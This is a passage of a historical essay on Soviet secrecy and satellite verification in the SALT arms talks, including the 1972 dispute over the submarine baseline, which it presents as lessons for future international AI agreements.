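# Soviet secrecy and satellite verification in SALT, and what they show for AI agreements

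## What SALT limited and what each side could see of the other

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union ran from November 1969 to June 1979 in two rounds, SALT I and SALT II. They produced the first agreements in which the two countries accepted limits on their long-range nuclear weapons. For most of that decade, Soviet negotiators disclosed very little about their own forces. Each government still checked the other's compliance, mainly with satellites, and neither sent inspectors onto the other's territory. Researchers studying international agreements on artificial intelligence have returned to this record because a government that agreed to limit its AI programme might be just as unwilling to describe it.

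### The weapons

SALT dealt with weapons that could reach one country from the other. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket that carries a warhead through space to its target. In 1972 the negotiators set an ICBM's minimum range at the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental USSR. The usual figure today is 5,500 kilometres. Most ICBMs stood in silos, which are underground concrete shafts with heavy lids. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) launches from a tube in a submarine's hull. Heavy bombers are aircraft that can fly from one country to the other.

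SALT's main unit of count was the launcher, which is the silo, submarine tube or other device that fires a missile. The parties limited launchers rather than the missiles themselves, which a country can keep in a warehouse.

Launcher counts don't show how much payload a missile can lift, called its throw-weight, or how many warheads it carries. Soviet missiles generally had much more throw-weight than American ones. A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) carries several warheads, each aimed at its own target. The United States was fitting MIRVs to its missiles during the SALT I talks, so it gained warheads without adding launchers.

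### What the parties wanted and what they signed

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was rapidly building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reprints a State Department account, the Soviet total rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the SALT I years, while the United States had stayed at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched ballistic missiles since 1967. American officials wanted to stop that growth and worried most about the largest Soviet missiles, which might one day carry enough accurate warheads to destroy American ICBMs in their silos. Soviet negotiators wanted limits on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, the radars and interceptor rockets meant to shoot down incoming warheads. They also wanted the limits to count American "forward-based" aircraft and missiles stationed near Soviet territory,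 but the United States refused.

Both sides had reason to fear ABM systems, because the obvious response to missile defences is to build enough missiles to overwhelm them. They disagreed about whether to negotiate limits on defensive and offensive weapons together, and each later took the other's position. In 1966 and 1967, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, the United States proposed giving up ABM deployment and the Soviet Union asked to include offensive weapons. Once the talks began, the Soviet Union wanted to discuss only ABM systems, while the United States insisted on at least beginning to limit offensive weapons. In May 1971 they settled on a full treaty for defensive systems and a partial limit on offensive weapons.

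President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both documents in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and both entered into force on 3 October. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut that to one site. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw from the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 (Bush, 2002, *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*).

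The other document, the Interim Agreement, was a five-year freeze on missile launchers. Under the *Interim Agreement* (1972, Federation of American Scientists text), the parties agreed not to start building new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, not to convert launchers for light or old ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones, and to keep submarine launchers within ceilings in an attached protocol. It did not limit bombers, warheads or MIRVs. As an executive agreement, it did not need the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty, but both houses of Congress approved it and asked that any future treaty not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. It expired in October 1977 with no successor ready, but in the last days of September each government had separately announced that it would keep observing the limits if the other did.

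The SALT II talks opened in November 1972, with the United States seeking equal numbers on both sides, some reductions, and restraints on new technology. President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979, along with a short protocol and a statement of principles for a third round. The treaty was to run to 1985 and limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, with lower ceilings for MIRVed systems. Carter sent it to the Senate, but on 3 January 1980 he asked the Senate to delay its debate because Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan. The treaty never entered into force, though both governments said they would keep to its terms. According to the Federation of American Scientists' chronology, that arrangement lasted, amid American charges of Soviet violations, until President Ronald Reagan declared in May 1986 that the United States would no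 longer base its forces on the SALT limits. From October 1977, therefore, the limits on offensive weapons rested on paired political statements, with no treaty in force.

### Looking from outside

All three agreements relied on "national technical means" (NTM) for verification. This is the treaty term for a state's own satellites, radars and listening stations, which each collect a different kind of information from outside the other state's territory.

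Most of the counting relied on photographic satellites. A satellite in a low orbit over the poles passes above nearly every part of the earth as the planet turns. The American satellites of the 1960s and early 1970s took pictures on film and dropped it in capsules, which aircraft caught in mid-air over the Pacific. From the end of 1976, a newer type sent its pictures by radio. Photo-interpreters then compared images of the same place taken weeks or months apart. Cloud and darkness limited what the cameras could photograph, and roofs hid whatever was under them. Because orbits are predictable, a country could also work out roughly when to keep something indoors.

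Radars tracked missiles in flight. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to measure an object's distance, speed and path. A good enough radar can also give some idea of the object's size and of how many pieces a missile has released. The United States had large radars near the routes of Soviet test flights, in Turkey and in the Aleutian Islands off Alaska. Listening posts, some of them in Turkey and northern Iran, picked up radio traffic and telemetry, the measurements that a test missile transmits to engineers on the ground.

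Satellite photography is very well suited to finding silos. Workers need many months to dig and line a silo, they bring in heavy machinery by road or rail, and the finished silo does not move. An interpreter can find it before it holds a missile. The CIA's count of 22 May 1972, *Soviet Strategic Missile Launchers*, four days before the Moscow signing, therefore lists launchers in operation (1,527 ICBM launchers) separately from launchers still under construction (91). Interpreters could count silos in photographs, but the purpose of the missiles inside was a matter of judgement. Another secret CIA estimate, *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*, again gave 1,527 launchers for October 1972, but 120 of them, at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, held missiles possibly meant for targets in Europe.

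Warheads are hard to count by satellite. A warhead is small enough to move by truck, it is kept in a bunker or under a missile's nose cone, and a closed silo looks the same from above whether the missile inside carries one warhead or ten. During test flights, radar and telemetry can show how many warheads a type of missile is able to release, but not how many a particular missile in a silo carries. SALT II's negotiators therefore agreed to count every missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs as a MIRVed missile.

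SALT limited what satellites could count. *SALT II*, the Department of Defense's official history of the period, holds that the agreements made the arms race worse because they capped launchers but allowed modernisation. By its account, both sides put more and better warheads on the missiles they had, which gave an advantage to whoever fired first. That judgement comes from a department whose secretary in the mid-1970s, James Schlesinger, had argued for bargaining over throw-weight rather than launcher numbers. It is hard to say how much of the MIRV build-up would have happened anyway, since the American programme was well under way before anyone signed, but the competition did move into the quantities that the 1972 agreements did not limit.

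### An open arsenal and a closed one

Satellites gave each government a view of the other's launchers. For American forces, Soviet officials hardly needed one.

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told a meeting of businessmen in Virginia that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and many more medium bombers able to reach the Soviet Union. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed excerpts and noted that President Kennedy had approved the speech. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave more detail in a San Francisco speech on 18 September 1967, *"Mutual Deterrence"* (McNamara 1967). He listed 1,000 Minuteman ICBM launchers, 41 Polaris submarines with 656 launchers, and about 600 long-range bombers, about 40 percent of which were always on high alert. The secretary's annual report to Congress contained still more. For $2.10, including postage, anyone could order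 from the Government Printing Office the *Annual Defense Department Report FY 1974*, which Richardson (1973) presented to a House committee on 10 April 1973.

This was partly democratic habit, since Congress had to vote the money and wanted to know what it bought. It was also partly strategy, because a country that wants to deter an attack has a reason to advertise its strength. Gilpatric recalled, in an interview that WGBH preserves, that his 1961 speech culminated an effort to "get the word out" that the United States was ahead, after the new administration had found that the supposed Soviet lead in missiles did not exist.

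Washington also published estimates of Soviet forces. McNamara's last report to Congress, in February 1968, put Soviet ICBMs at more than 700, more than twice the figure of a year earlier, according to a broadcast of the time that Bill Downs CBS reproduces as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016). In April 1971, while the talks were in session in Vienna, President Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, told American newspaper publishers that the Soviet Union had begun building a new and extensive ICBM system. The New Zealand Press Association's *Missile parity fears* reported his statement the next day. A Soviet diplomat could read in a newspaper what the Pentagon believed, or wanted others to think it believed, about weapons that his own government would not discuss.

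The published estimates were selected from a larger body of secret work. A CIA memorandum of March 1971, *Characterization and Gist of Secretary of Defense Statement*, remarks on how heavily Laird's statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee that month drew on secret Defense Department intelligence, and the CIA's own launcher counts stayed classified for decades. The figures American officials presented in the talks were a third set, distinct from the published and secret ones, although the three could coincide. A NATO paper (1973) gives the Soviet ICBM ceiling under the Interim Agreement as 1,618. The agreement contains no ICBM total for either country, only the ban on new starts and an agreed statement that launchers already under construction could be finished. But the CIA's two figures of 22 May 1972 add up to exactly 1,618.

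The Soviet government published nothing comparable. It issued no inventory of its missiles and gave its defence budget as a single figure that few foreigners believed. It kept even the names of its weapons secret, so Western officials used their own labels, such as SS-9 for the largest Soviet ICBM of the late 1960s.

### Why nobody could send inspectors

Inspection is the usual way to check what a closed country is doing, and American governments had repeatedly proposed it. Soviet leaders replied that inspection was a form of spying. In 1955 President Eisenhower suggested that the two countries exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called this an espionage plot. At the end of 1962, during talks on a nuclear test ban, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, but the United States would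 not accept fewer than seven. The 1963 treaty banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Underground tests, for which the United States had wanted inspectors, continued.

The charge of espionage had some basis, because an inspector who confirms a count of missiles also learns where they are, and an enemy would strike those places first. Inspection would also have exposed weakness. In January 1964 the United States proposed a verified freeze on both countries' strategic weapons. NTI attributes the Soviet refusal to American numerical superiority at the time, which a freeze would have preserved. By 1969 that reason had mostly gone because the Soviet Union had nearly caught up, but Soviet leaders still resisted inspectors. In April 1970 the American delegation tied a ban on MIRVs to on-site inspection, and the Soviet side rejected the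 proposal. The State Department account describes intensive research, before the 1972 signing, into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory.

Soviet leaders eventually let American inspectors into missile bases under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, divides the US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements by whether they included such inspections. Under some, the parties watched each other only with satellites and presumably spies. Under others, they also declared the number, type and location of their weapons and let inspectors verify the declarations. Baker finds no known major failure in the second, stronger kind, and he bases his suggestions for AI on it. States would disclose where their data centres are and let inspectors examine the chips. SALT belongs to the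 first kind, so it helps show what two parties can agree on and check in the harder case where one declares little and admits no inspectors.

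## Negotiating in American numbers, 1969–1972

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, said that in the whole history of the SALT talks "not a single time did the Russians mention a figure" for their own nuclear weapons. Soviet negotiators waited for the Americans to offer numbers, then said yes or no, and occasionally added or subtracted something. The names used for the weapons were also American. Dobrynin made the remark in May 1994 at a meeting of former Soviet and American officials at Musgrove Plantation in Georgia, held to discuss the negotiations of the Carter and Brezhnev years. *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, by Savranskaya and Welch, contains the transcript.

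Dobrynin returned to the names on the second day, in a session whose transcript the National Security Archive, a research library of declassified documents, also holds. His example was the Tupolev Tu-22M, a Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire. Dobrynin wrote "Backfire" even in his own telegrams to Moscow, and never used the secret Russian designation for any bomb, missile or plane. He saw the aircraft only in a photograph in an American magazine. He once asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, why the diplomats working on the talks could not visit a factory or airfield to see the bombers. It was impossible because the bombers were top secret. Over the years, he said, he began half-consciously to believe that the Americans knew more about Soviet weapons than he and his colleagues did.

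The Soviet government signed a submarine figure in 1972 and a table of its own forces in 1979, so Dobrynin's "not a single time" is not literally true. Soviet officials also proposed some of the ceilings. At the same conference, General Nikolai Detinov recalled that they proposed lowering the overall SALT II limit from 2,400 to 2,250 in the spring of 1977. Dobrynin had never sat on the SALT delegation, he was speaking more than twenty years after SALT I, and he admitted exaggerating somewhat how simple Soviet diplomacy had been. His account still fairly describes the first round, when Soviet delegates volunteered almost nothing about their country's forces.

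### Who in Moscow had the figures

The Soviet General Staff, the military's central planning body, knew how many missiles the country had, but the Foreign Ministry did not. When Dobrynin said "we" at Musgrove, he specified that he meant the diplomats. He told the Americans that the Foreign Ministry knew very little about military thinking, long-range plans, or even which weapons were coming. He and his colleagues learned what they knew about nuclear war from American sources. Dobrynin had a degree from the Moscow Aviation Institute and friends at an aircraft design bureau, so he could have followed a technical briefing, but no one gave him one. Some officers did tell him things privately and asked him not to name them.

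A few diplomats knew more. Georgy Kornienko, a senior official in the ministry, belonged to an interdepartmental commission known as the Five, which worked out Soviet positions. Dobrynin thought that even Kornienko's knowledge of weapons was shaky. Gromyko, the foreign minister, was not much better informed. He usually spoke without notes but read from his papers on highly technical points, as Cyrus Vance, who had negotiated with him as Carter's secretary of state, recalled at Musgrove.

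Two generals at the conference, Detinov and Viktor Starodubov, gave a different account. In Dobrynin's summary, they maintained that the military had a proper plan and took future weapons into account when it prepared for the talks. Dobrynin said the military might well have had a plan, but the diplomats couldn't see it. He also said that the officers, diplomats and KGB men on the delegations worked well together abroad, although their institutions at home did not. He called the problem a gap in communications rather than a disagreement.

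So the phrase "reliance on American data" describes the Soviet diplomats but not the Soviet state. Recollections from both sides suggest roughly how the Soviets handled an American figure. An American delegate read it out, and the Soviet delegation reported it to Moscow, where officers could compare it with their own records, which no American ever saw. The delegation then received an instruction, often without a reason. Dobrynin remembered instructions not to compromise on a point and merely to inform the Americans of the Soviet position, with no indication of what Moscow really wanted. In a WGBH interview, a Soviet participant in SALT I described the same routine more favourably. He said the delegates thought the question through, contacted their capital, and replied only when the answer had "sufficiently ripened".

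The people who understood the weapons mostly stayed out of the top-level bargaining. In Dobrynin's account of the Vienna summit of June 1979, Brezhnev had to press his defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, to meet the American secretary of defense. Ustinov first replied that talking to Americans was a job for Gromyko and Dobrynin. He eventually went, offered a concession that Gromyko had let him use, got nothing in return, and came back swearing never to negotiate with Americans again.

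Secrecy was one reason for the split, but the split also gave the military power over policy. It is hard to overrule an official on whether to give up a missile when only that official knows what it can do. Dobrynin asked what argument he could have made if a general had told him that one missile was worth another at a ratio of one to five. The pattern seems to have outlasted the Soviet Union. *Russian Military Role in US Russian Arms Control* (2024), a study by the American research organisation CNA, finds that the military's influence on arms control policy varies with its ability to monopolise information and keep civilian officials out.

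### The Ogarkov story

Historians often illustrate this split with an anecdote about Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer on the Soviet delegation and later chief of the General Staff. The political scientist Graham Allison told it in a March 1974 magazine essay, *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*. At one of the early formal sessions, Vladimir Semenov, the deputy foreign minister who led the Soviet delegation, became confused about which missile was larger, the rather small American Minuteman or the enormous Soviet SS-9. Ogarkov broke in, against Soviet protocol, and corrected him. He then asked a ranking American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware. In Allison's version, Ogarkov explained that "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues".

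Allison was not at the talks. His title comes from *Cold Dawn*, journalist John Newhouse's 1973 history of SALT I, and Newhouse is very probably his source. Two American participants, Gerard Smith and Raymond Garthoff, also wrote books about the negotiations, but not until the 1980s, years after the anecdote was first printed. The anecdote can therefore be traced only to Newhouse, an American who was not at the talks either. Allison's version gives no date and doesn't name the American Ogarkov spoke to.

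The published diplomatic record does little to confirm or refute the story of Ogarkov's request. The State Department's *Index* to its volume of SALT I documents lists him only under document 41, which it also lists for the make-up of the two delegations at the opening round in Helsinki. The lack of other entries is weak evidence against the story, because the volume prints only a selection of documents. The State Department editors say the records of discussions between the delegations are in the department's Central File. If an American wrote a memorandum of the request, it is most likely there.

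The story is believable but thinly attested. Dobrynin's testimony supports its substance from the Soviet side, since he described the same ignorance among diplomats and the same reluctance among officers to inform them. It does not confirm that Ogarkov said these words, or that the mix-up over the two missiles prompted them. If he did say something like this, he seems to have been less bothered by what the Americans knew about Soviet missiles than by the prospect of Soviet civilians hearing it.

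### One American figure, from the table to the treaty

The best-documented case of the Soviets replying to an American number is the proposal of 4 August 1970. William Van Cleave, a political scientist who had worked on SALT in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 1969 to 1971 and had advised the delegation, told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 1972 what happened to the proposal. The hearing was closed, and the Defense Department cleared the transcript before the subcommittee printed it, with deletions, in the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* (1973).

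In April 1970 the American delegation put forward two alternative packages. One combined limits on numbers with possible limits on MIRVs. The other set equal totals for land-based and submarine missiles and reduced the number of land-based launchers. The Soviet delegation responded to both by repeating its general principles and avoiding specifics, especially numbers. After about two months Washington began to prepare a third package that took account of the general Soviet objections. The American delegation started explaining it on 24 July, eleven days before its formal date.

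Van Cleave would not confirm the package's figures, because the government had not released the proposal, but he discussed a chart belonging to the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Henry Jackson. The chart showed a ceiling of 1,900 ICBM and submarine launchers for each country, of which no more than 250 could be for heavy ICBMs. A *New York Times* article of 25 July 1970 had reported the same ceiling of 1,900, but with heavy bombers included. The United States had 1,710 missile launchers, so a ceiling of 1,900 on missiles alone would have let it add 190. With bombers included, according to the newspaper, the United States would have had to give up about 300 weapons, while the Soviet Union could have added 250.

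Both figures were limits rather than counts of what the Soviet Union had at the time, but the second was clearly based on American estimates. "Heavy ICBM" was an American category, and the Soviet missile that fit it was the SS-9. To accept or amend the figure of 250, a Soviet delegate would have had to know how many SS-9s his country had and how many more it planned to build.

The Soviet delegation did not offer another number. It asked for small meetings on the technical details, which Van Cleave remembered as sessions in which the Soviets asked questions and the Americans answered. It then rejected the proposal and, at the next round of talks, presented a draft treaty that covered missile defences but not offensive missiles. The draft adopted one element of the American package, a limit that allowed each country to defend only its capital.

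The talks then deadlocked, and according to Nazarkin (2021) it took a year and a half of negotiation to reach the agreement of 20 May 1971 on what the two governments would negotiate. Dobrynin played a large part in this through private talks with Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, which were kept from the American delegation. The State Department index lists ten documents on their discussions of missile defence. The May announcement contained no numbers, so an ambassador without access to his own country's figures could negotiate it.

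By then the Americans had dropped equal ceilings in favour of a freeze, which the parties signed in the Interim Agreement. The agreement bans new ICBM silos from a set date but does not state a total. Its third article, as reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), limits submarine launchers to "the numbers operational and under construction" on the day of signature. Neither the 1,900 nor the 250 appears in the agreement, and the only figures are those for submarines in the attached protocol. A freeze on silos suited a party that would not say how many it had, because a satellite could photograph a new silo whether or not the two governments agreed on the number of old ones.

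The Soviet side sometimes supplied wording for the freeze. At the Moscow summit in May 1972, Gromyko and Kissinger went through the remaining points on offensive missiles. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records Kissinger accepting the Soviet formulation of a sentence, which said that the size of ICBM silos "will not be increased" but gave no measurement. Gromyko replied that he was ready to make a concession to the Americans on that point.

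### What each side gained and gave away

Using American numbers gave Washington an obvious advantage, because its officials decided what the two governments were counting. They defined the heavy missile, drew up the packages, and could shape a proposal to suit American programmes. The MIRV offer of April 1970, for example, would have banned testing and deployment but not production. An American delegate told WGBH that the United States had already tested a MIRV, so it could lawfully have made and stored thousands, while the Soviet Union could not have run the tests it needed to develop one. The delegation asked Washington for permission to add a ban on production, but the White House refused. Senior Soviet officials later told the same delegate that they thought their government would have agreed to a ban on testing, even though it was behind in developing MIRVs. Kissinger believed otherwise,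 and since the delegation never made the fuller offer, there is no way to know.

Soviet negotiators shaped some of the vocabulary without giving any Soviet numbers. They introduced the term "forward-based systems", and Van Cleave complained that his American colleagues had adopted it and let the other side redefine the subject.

The drawback of supplying the figures was that they showed what American intelligence could see. The defense secretaries' announcements had already made part of that public, but a detailed discussion between negotiators reveals more. The General Staff could compare each American figure with the true one and learn how good the satellites were. If an American list had left out a real site, Soviet officers would have learned that their concealment there had worked. How much they learned in this way is unknown. The proposal of August 1970 probably taught them little,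 since a round ceiling such as 1,900 reveals far less about intelligence sources than a list of bases does.

Soviet assent to an American estimate was also little evidence that the estimate was right, because the Soviet side had a reason to accept an error in either direction. It could keep the uncounted weapons if the estimate was too low, and a limit based on too high an estimate would leave it room to build. Only a correction would have carried much information, and even that could be false. The American government therefore had to be confident in its own count before it signed.

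The arrangement protected Soviet secrets but made it harder for Soviet diplomats to negotiate. Arms control consists largely of giving up some of one weapon for a limit on another, and a diplomat who doesn't know what either weapon is worth cannot judge the trade. Dobrynin said that Soviet positions amounted to a demand for equal numbers and an instruction not to move until the Americans agreed. He found it hard even to report home, since he couldn't always tell whether an American argument about nuclear strategy was serious or was meant to impress him. Moscow sometimes asked him to find things out from the Americans, and he used the talks to educate himself. The Soviet participant whom WGBH interviewed said that the delegation barely knew the subject at first, and that learning the American positions helped them formulate their own.

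### Van Cleave's case and the replies to it

Van Cleave thought this had gone badly for the United States. He told the subcommittee that American officials treated SALT as a seminar in which good analysis would bring both parties to the same answer. They spent 1969 and 1970 building intricate packages, bargained over them inside their own government, and presented the result to the Soviets as a nearly finished product. When the Soviet delegation didn't respond, they produced another. He said the supposed dialogue about strategy had been mostly an American monologue, and he warned that private conversations between delegates risked becoming "a one-way flow of information" that could reveal American fallback positions. He borrowed a comparison between negotiating with the Soviets and using a slot machine, which sometimes paid out but which there was no point in reasoning with.

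Van Cleave saw no sign that delay had hurt the Soviet side, and his best evidence was how the numbers changed during the talks. When the talks opened, by his recollection, the United States had about 1,700 missile launchers on land and at sea and the Soviet Union had 1,200 or 1,300. By May 1971 the Soviet total was around 2,000 and the American total was unchanged. If Jackson's chart was right, the Soviet Union had by then passed the ceiling of 1,900 that its delegation had rejected a few months earlier. The American position on missile defence had gone from twelve planned sites to four, then three, then two, and the treaty left the United States with only one site to protect its missiles.

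American participants did not accept Van Cleave's picture of the private talks. Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, gave his version in an oral history recorded by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998). Gerard Smith, the head of the delegation, wanted exploratory conversations with Semenov, but Semenov refused and privately named two of his own people to meet Garthoff instead. Garthoff said this kept Semenov at one remove from matters in which he had little expertise and let Moscow disown anything his aides had said. Garthoff said he reported these conversations fully to Smith, normally to the other senior delegates as well, and by cable to Washington. He also recalled that staff at the Defense Department, where Van Cleave had worked, resented being left out of them.

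The charge that the talks were a monologue needs some qualification. On 27 April 1970 Semenov argued in a full session that multiple warheads did not make deterrence any safer. He said Americans reasoned as if fixed launchers "with precisely established coordinates" were the only weapons. Submarines carried missiles too, he argued, and early-warning systems meant that a silo might already be empty when an attacker's warhead reached it. That last point was a significant one for a Soviet official to make, because it referred to launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles as soon as radars report an attack. The National Security Archive's *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973) quotes the statement. Semenov may have been reading an argument written by officers, since Dobrynin says the military developed the Soviet positions. Either way, the Americans learned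 something about Soviet doctrine from it.

Van Cleave could not have known in 1972 how little the Soviet negotiators had been told. He took their silence on numbers for a deliberate strategy of waiting while the Americans kept improving their own offers. Dobrynin's account suggests that much of the silence came from ignorance, and that Moscow also kept the delegation under tight control. Both explanations can be true. The General Staff, which refused to brief the diplomats, may have noticed that this also made them very hard to move, and the outcome of 1972 gave it no reason to change. But if ignorance accounts for a good part of the silence, a tougher American delegation would not have obtained Soviet figures either, because the Soviet negotiators did not have them.

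Much of Van Cleave's complaint was about concessions, which had little to do with who supplied the figures. The damage he described came from how quickly Washington replaced one offer with the next. The Soviet Union would have kept digging silos in 1970 and 1971 whichever government had supplied the data. The talks could not deal with numbers unless someone supplied them, and only the American delegation was willing to.

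Senator Jackson shared his view of the delegation and had more power to act on it. Garthoff later learned that in June 1972, the month after the Moscow signing, Jackson had urged Nixon to replace the whole team. Nixon waited until after the November election. In January 1973 Smith left, and Garthoff lost his place along with most of the State Department and arms control agency officials who had worked on SALT I. Paul Nitze, the Defense Department's delegate, fought to stay and succeeded.

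When Jackson asked how the next round could go better, Van Cleave recommended a clear strategy, a few firm principles instead of elaborate packages, closer control over private conversations, and an outside review of the SALT I records. He did not suggest demanding Soviet data.

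## The 1972 submarine count and the undefined heavy missile

The freeze on silos needed no Soviet figures, but two other parts of the Interim Agreement depended on something only Moscow could supply. The submarine limits started from the number of launchers the Soviet Union already had, including those on boats it was still building. The ban on new heavy missiles depended on the definition of "heavy". The Soviet side did not provide everything the United States asked for on either point, and the United States signed anyway.

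### Boats under a roof

The Protocol to the Interim Agreement allowed the United States 710 launchers on 44 modern missile submarines and the Soviet Union 950 launchers on 62. Neither country had that many in May 1972. The United States had 656 launchers on 41 boats and, the Aerospace Corporation notes, could reach 710 only by giving up 54 older ICBM launchers. Each Soviet launcher above 740 had to replace an old one, either on an older submarine or in an ICBM force dating from before 1964. In the text that NTI reproduces, the 740 covers launchers on nuclear-powered submarines "operational and under construction".

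The baseline mattered because the higher it was, the more new submarines the Soviet Union could finish before it had to scrap anything.

Interpreters could count finished submarines at their piers. Unfinished ones were much harder to count because Soviet yards assembled them in large covered halls, and a hull became visible only when the yard moved it out towards the water. Until then, analysts had to infer the number from indirect signs such as the size of the hall and the pace of earlier launchings. Much of the total depended on such inference. The CIA estimated that 516 Soviet submarine launchers were operational on 1 October 1972, so a baseline of 740 assumed at least 224 more on boats that had not entered service four months after the signing.

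The American delegation tried to define "under construction" to cover launchers on submarines that were on building ways, in launch basins, being fitted out or on sea trials. A few days before the signing, Smith told Kissinger in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* that the Soviets accepted the American definition of "operational" but not this one, and had offered no alternative. His delegation believed the Soviets were keeping the definition flexible while they negotiated the numbers.

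### What 48 meant

The Soviet base figure was 48 modern submarines, and the Americans did not know which submarines it included. In a 19 May telegram, Kissinger (1972) told Smith to keep trying to find out. Two days later, in *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger (1972) rejected 48 as a base if it meant only the newest boats. He wrote that the right figure was about 41 to 43, "which corresponds to real situation".

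The American alternative was 740 launchers. Smith (1972) explained the figure to the White House in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 41 to 43 modern Y-class submarines, finished or under construction, with 608 to 652 launchers. The older diesel-powered G class and nuclear-powered H class had about 100 more. That gave a range of 708 to 752, and Smith called 740 "a relatively safe arbitrary figure" towards the upper end. It also fitted the ceiling of 950, since the Soviet Union had an estimated 209 old ICBM launchers to trade in, which would bring the total to 949.

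Every part of the proposed Soviet baseline was therefore an American estimate, and 48 may have been one too. On 25 May, at the Moscow summit, Kissinger went over the figures with Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers. According to the State Department record, Kissinger said 48 was his own number, combining the 41 to 43 boats in the American estimate with those the Soviets could build by trading in their G and H classes. These figures add up to about 48, since 100 launchers fill about six boats with sixteen tubes each. Smirnov understood 48 to mean modern boats only. He said Moscow had learned on 17 March, the day of a private meeting between Kissinger and Dobrynin, that Nixon would accept the number on that basis. Dobrynin agreed that Kissinger had mentioned the older classes in connection with 740 but not with 48. Kissinger reminded Dobrynin that he hadn't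 claimed to know all the details.

Brezhnev had given Nixon another explanation of the figure 48 earlier that week. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he described it as seven more than the Americans had, to compensate for Soviet geography. By that account, 48 was the number of submarines the Soviets were entitled to rather than a count of their submarines. When he asked Nixon to confirm the figure, Nixon answered, "Forty-eight new ones; actually 62."

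So Moscow may never have claimed to have 48 modern submarines, finished or half-finished. Kissinger thought it had, and told Smirnov that the Americans didn't believe the claim. The Soviets could have cleared this up with a list of hulls, but they didn't offer one. The Americans also caused some of the confusion, because Kissinger had passed the early figures through a private channel to an ambassador who did not know his own country's fleet.

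The two governments were arguing over five to seven submarines, less than a year's Soviet production. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), talking points from Kissinger's office, put that production at eight or nine a year.

### How 740 survived and changed its meaning

Kissinger offered Smirnov three options. The agreement could omit the baseline and require a retirement for every boat begun after the signing. It could keep the figure of 48 but count all nuclear-powered missile submarines, including old ones. Or it could use 740 launchers, or even 768 (48 boats with sixteen launchers each), and count the hundred launchers on the G and H classes.

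The delegation in Helsinki preferred to leave the number out. Smith thought this was the best basis for a rule of immediate replacement, because the rule would apply however many launchers the Soviet Union really had. The Americans would still have needed to work out which hull had entered a hall after the signing, but not the Soviet total. Smirnov wanted to settle on 740.

The two sides then discovered by accident that they agreed on the H-class submarines. Kissinger noticed that the Soviet draft referred to launchers on nuclear submarines, which ought to include the H class. Smirnov had to ask what the Americans meant by "H-class", then said that the Soviet figure had always covered all nuclear boats. The talks stopped for a performance of *Swan Lake* and resumed at 11.30 that night, with the diesel boats still in dispute. Kissinger proposed leaving the diesel boats' roughly 70 launchers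 out of the baseline, provided that any modern missile later placed on those boats counted towards the 950. The meeting broke up after midnight without an answer. Both sides expected no signing before Sunday, but they signed on Friday evening, on Kissinger's terms.

The Protocol thus included the figure of 740, but it no longer covered what it had covered in Smith's arithmetic. The table shows what each version allowed. "Modern" here excludes the G and H classes, and the launcher numbers are approximate.

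| Baseline | What it counted | Modern launchers allowed before any retirement | Old launchers to retire to reach 950 modern ones |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| American proposal | 740 on Y, H and G classes | 640 | 310 |
| Soviet figure of 48 boats | 768 on modern boats | 768 | 182 |
| Signed Protocol | 740 on all nuclear-powered boats | 710 | 240 |

The result was almost exactly halfway between the two positions. By the CIA's estimate of 608 to 652, the Soviet Union could add 58 to 102 modern launchers, enough for about four to six boats, without giving up any old ones.

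Smith and Kissinger quarrelled about this by cable that same night. In Smith (1972), *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation*, Smith suggested leaving out the diesel boats as a possible last resort. He then had second thoughts and warned that this would look like a "free ride" for the Soviets. Kissinger replied sharply, asking how 60 short-range missiles could be a free ride when they sat on submarines that had to surface to fire and the agreement would bar their modernisation. Kissinger was right about the old missiles, but the concession still helped Moscow by making room under the baseline for new ones.

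His defence of the bargain as a whole was stronger. Without it, the Soviet Union would have kept the old launchers and built as many new boats as it liked. The briefing notes projected 80 to 85 modern submarines within five years. The ceilings of 62 boats and 950 launchers applied whatever the true starting number was. The missing figure affected only how much the Soviet Union had to scrap before reaching those ceilings.

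### A limit on "heavy" missiles

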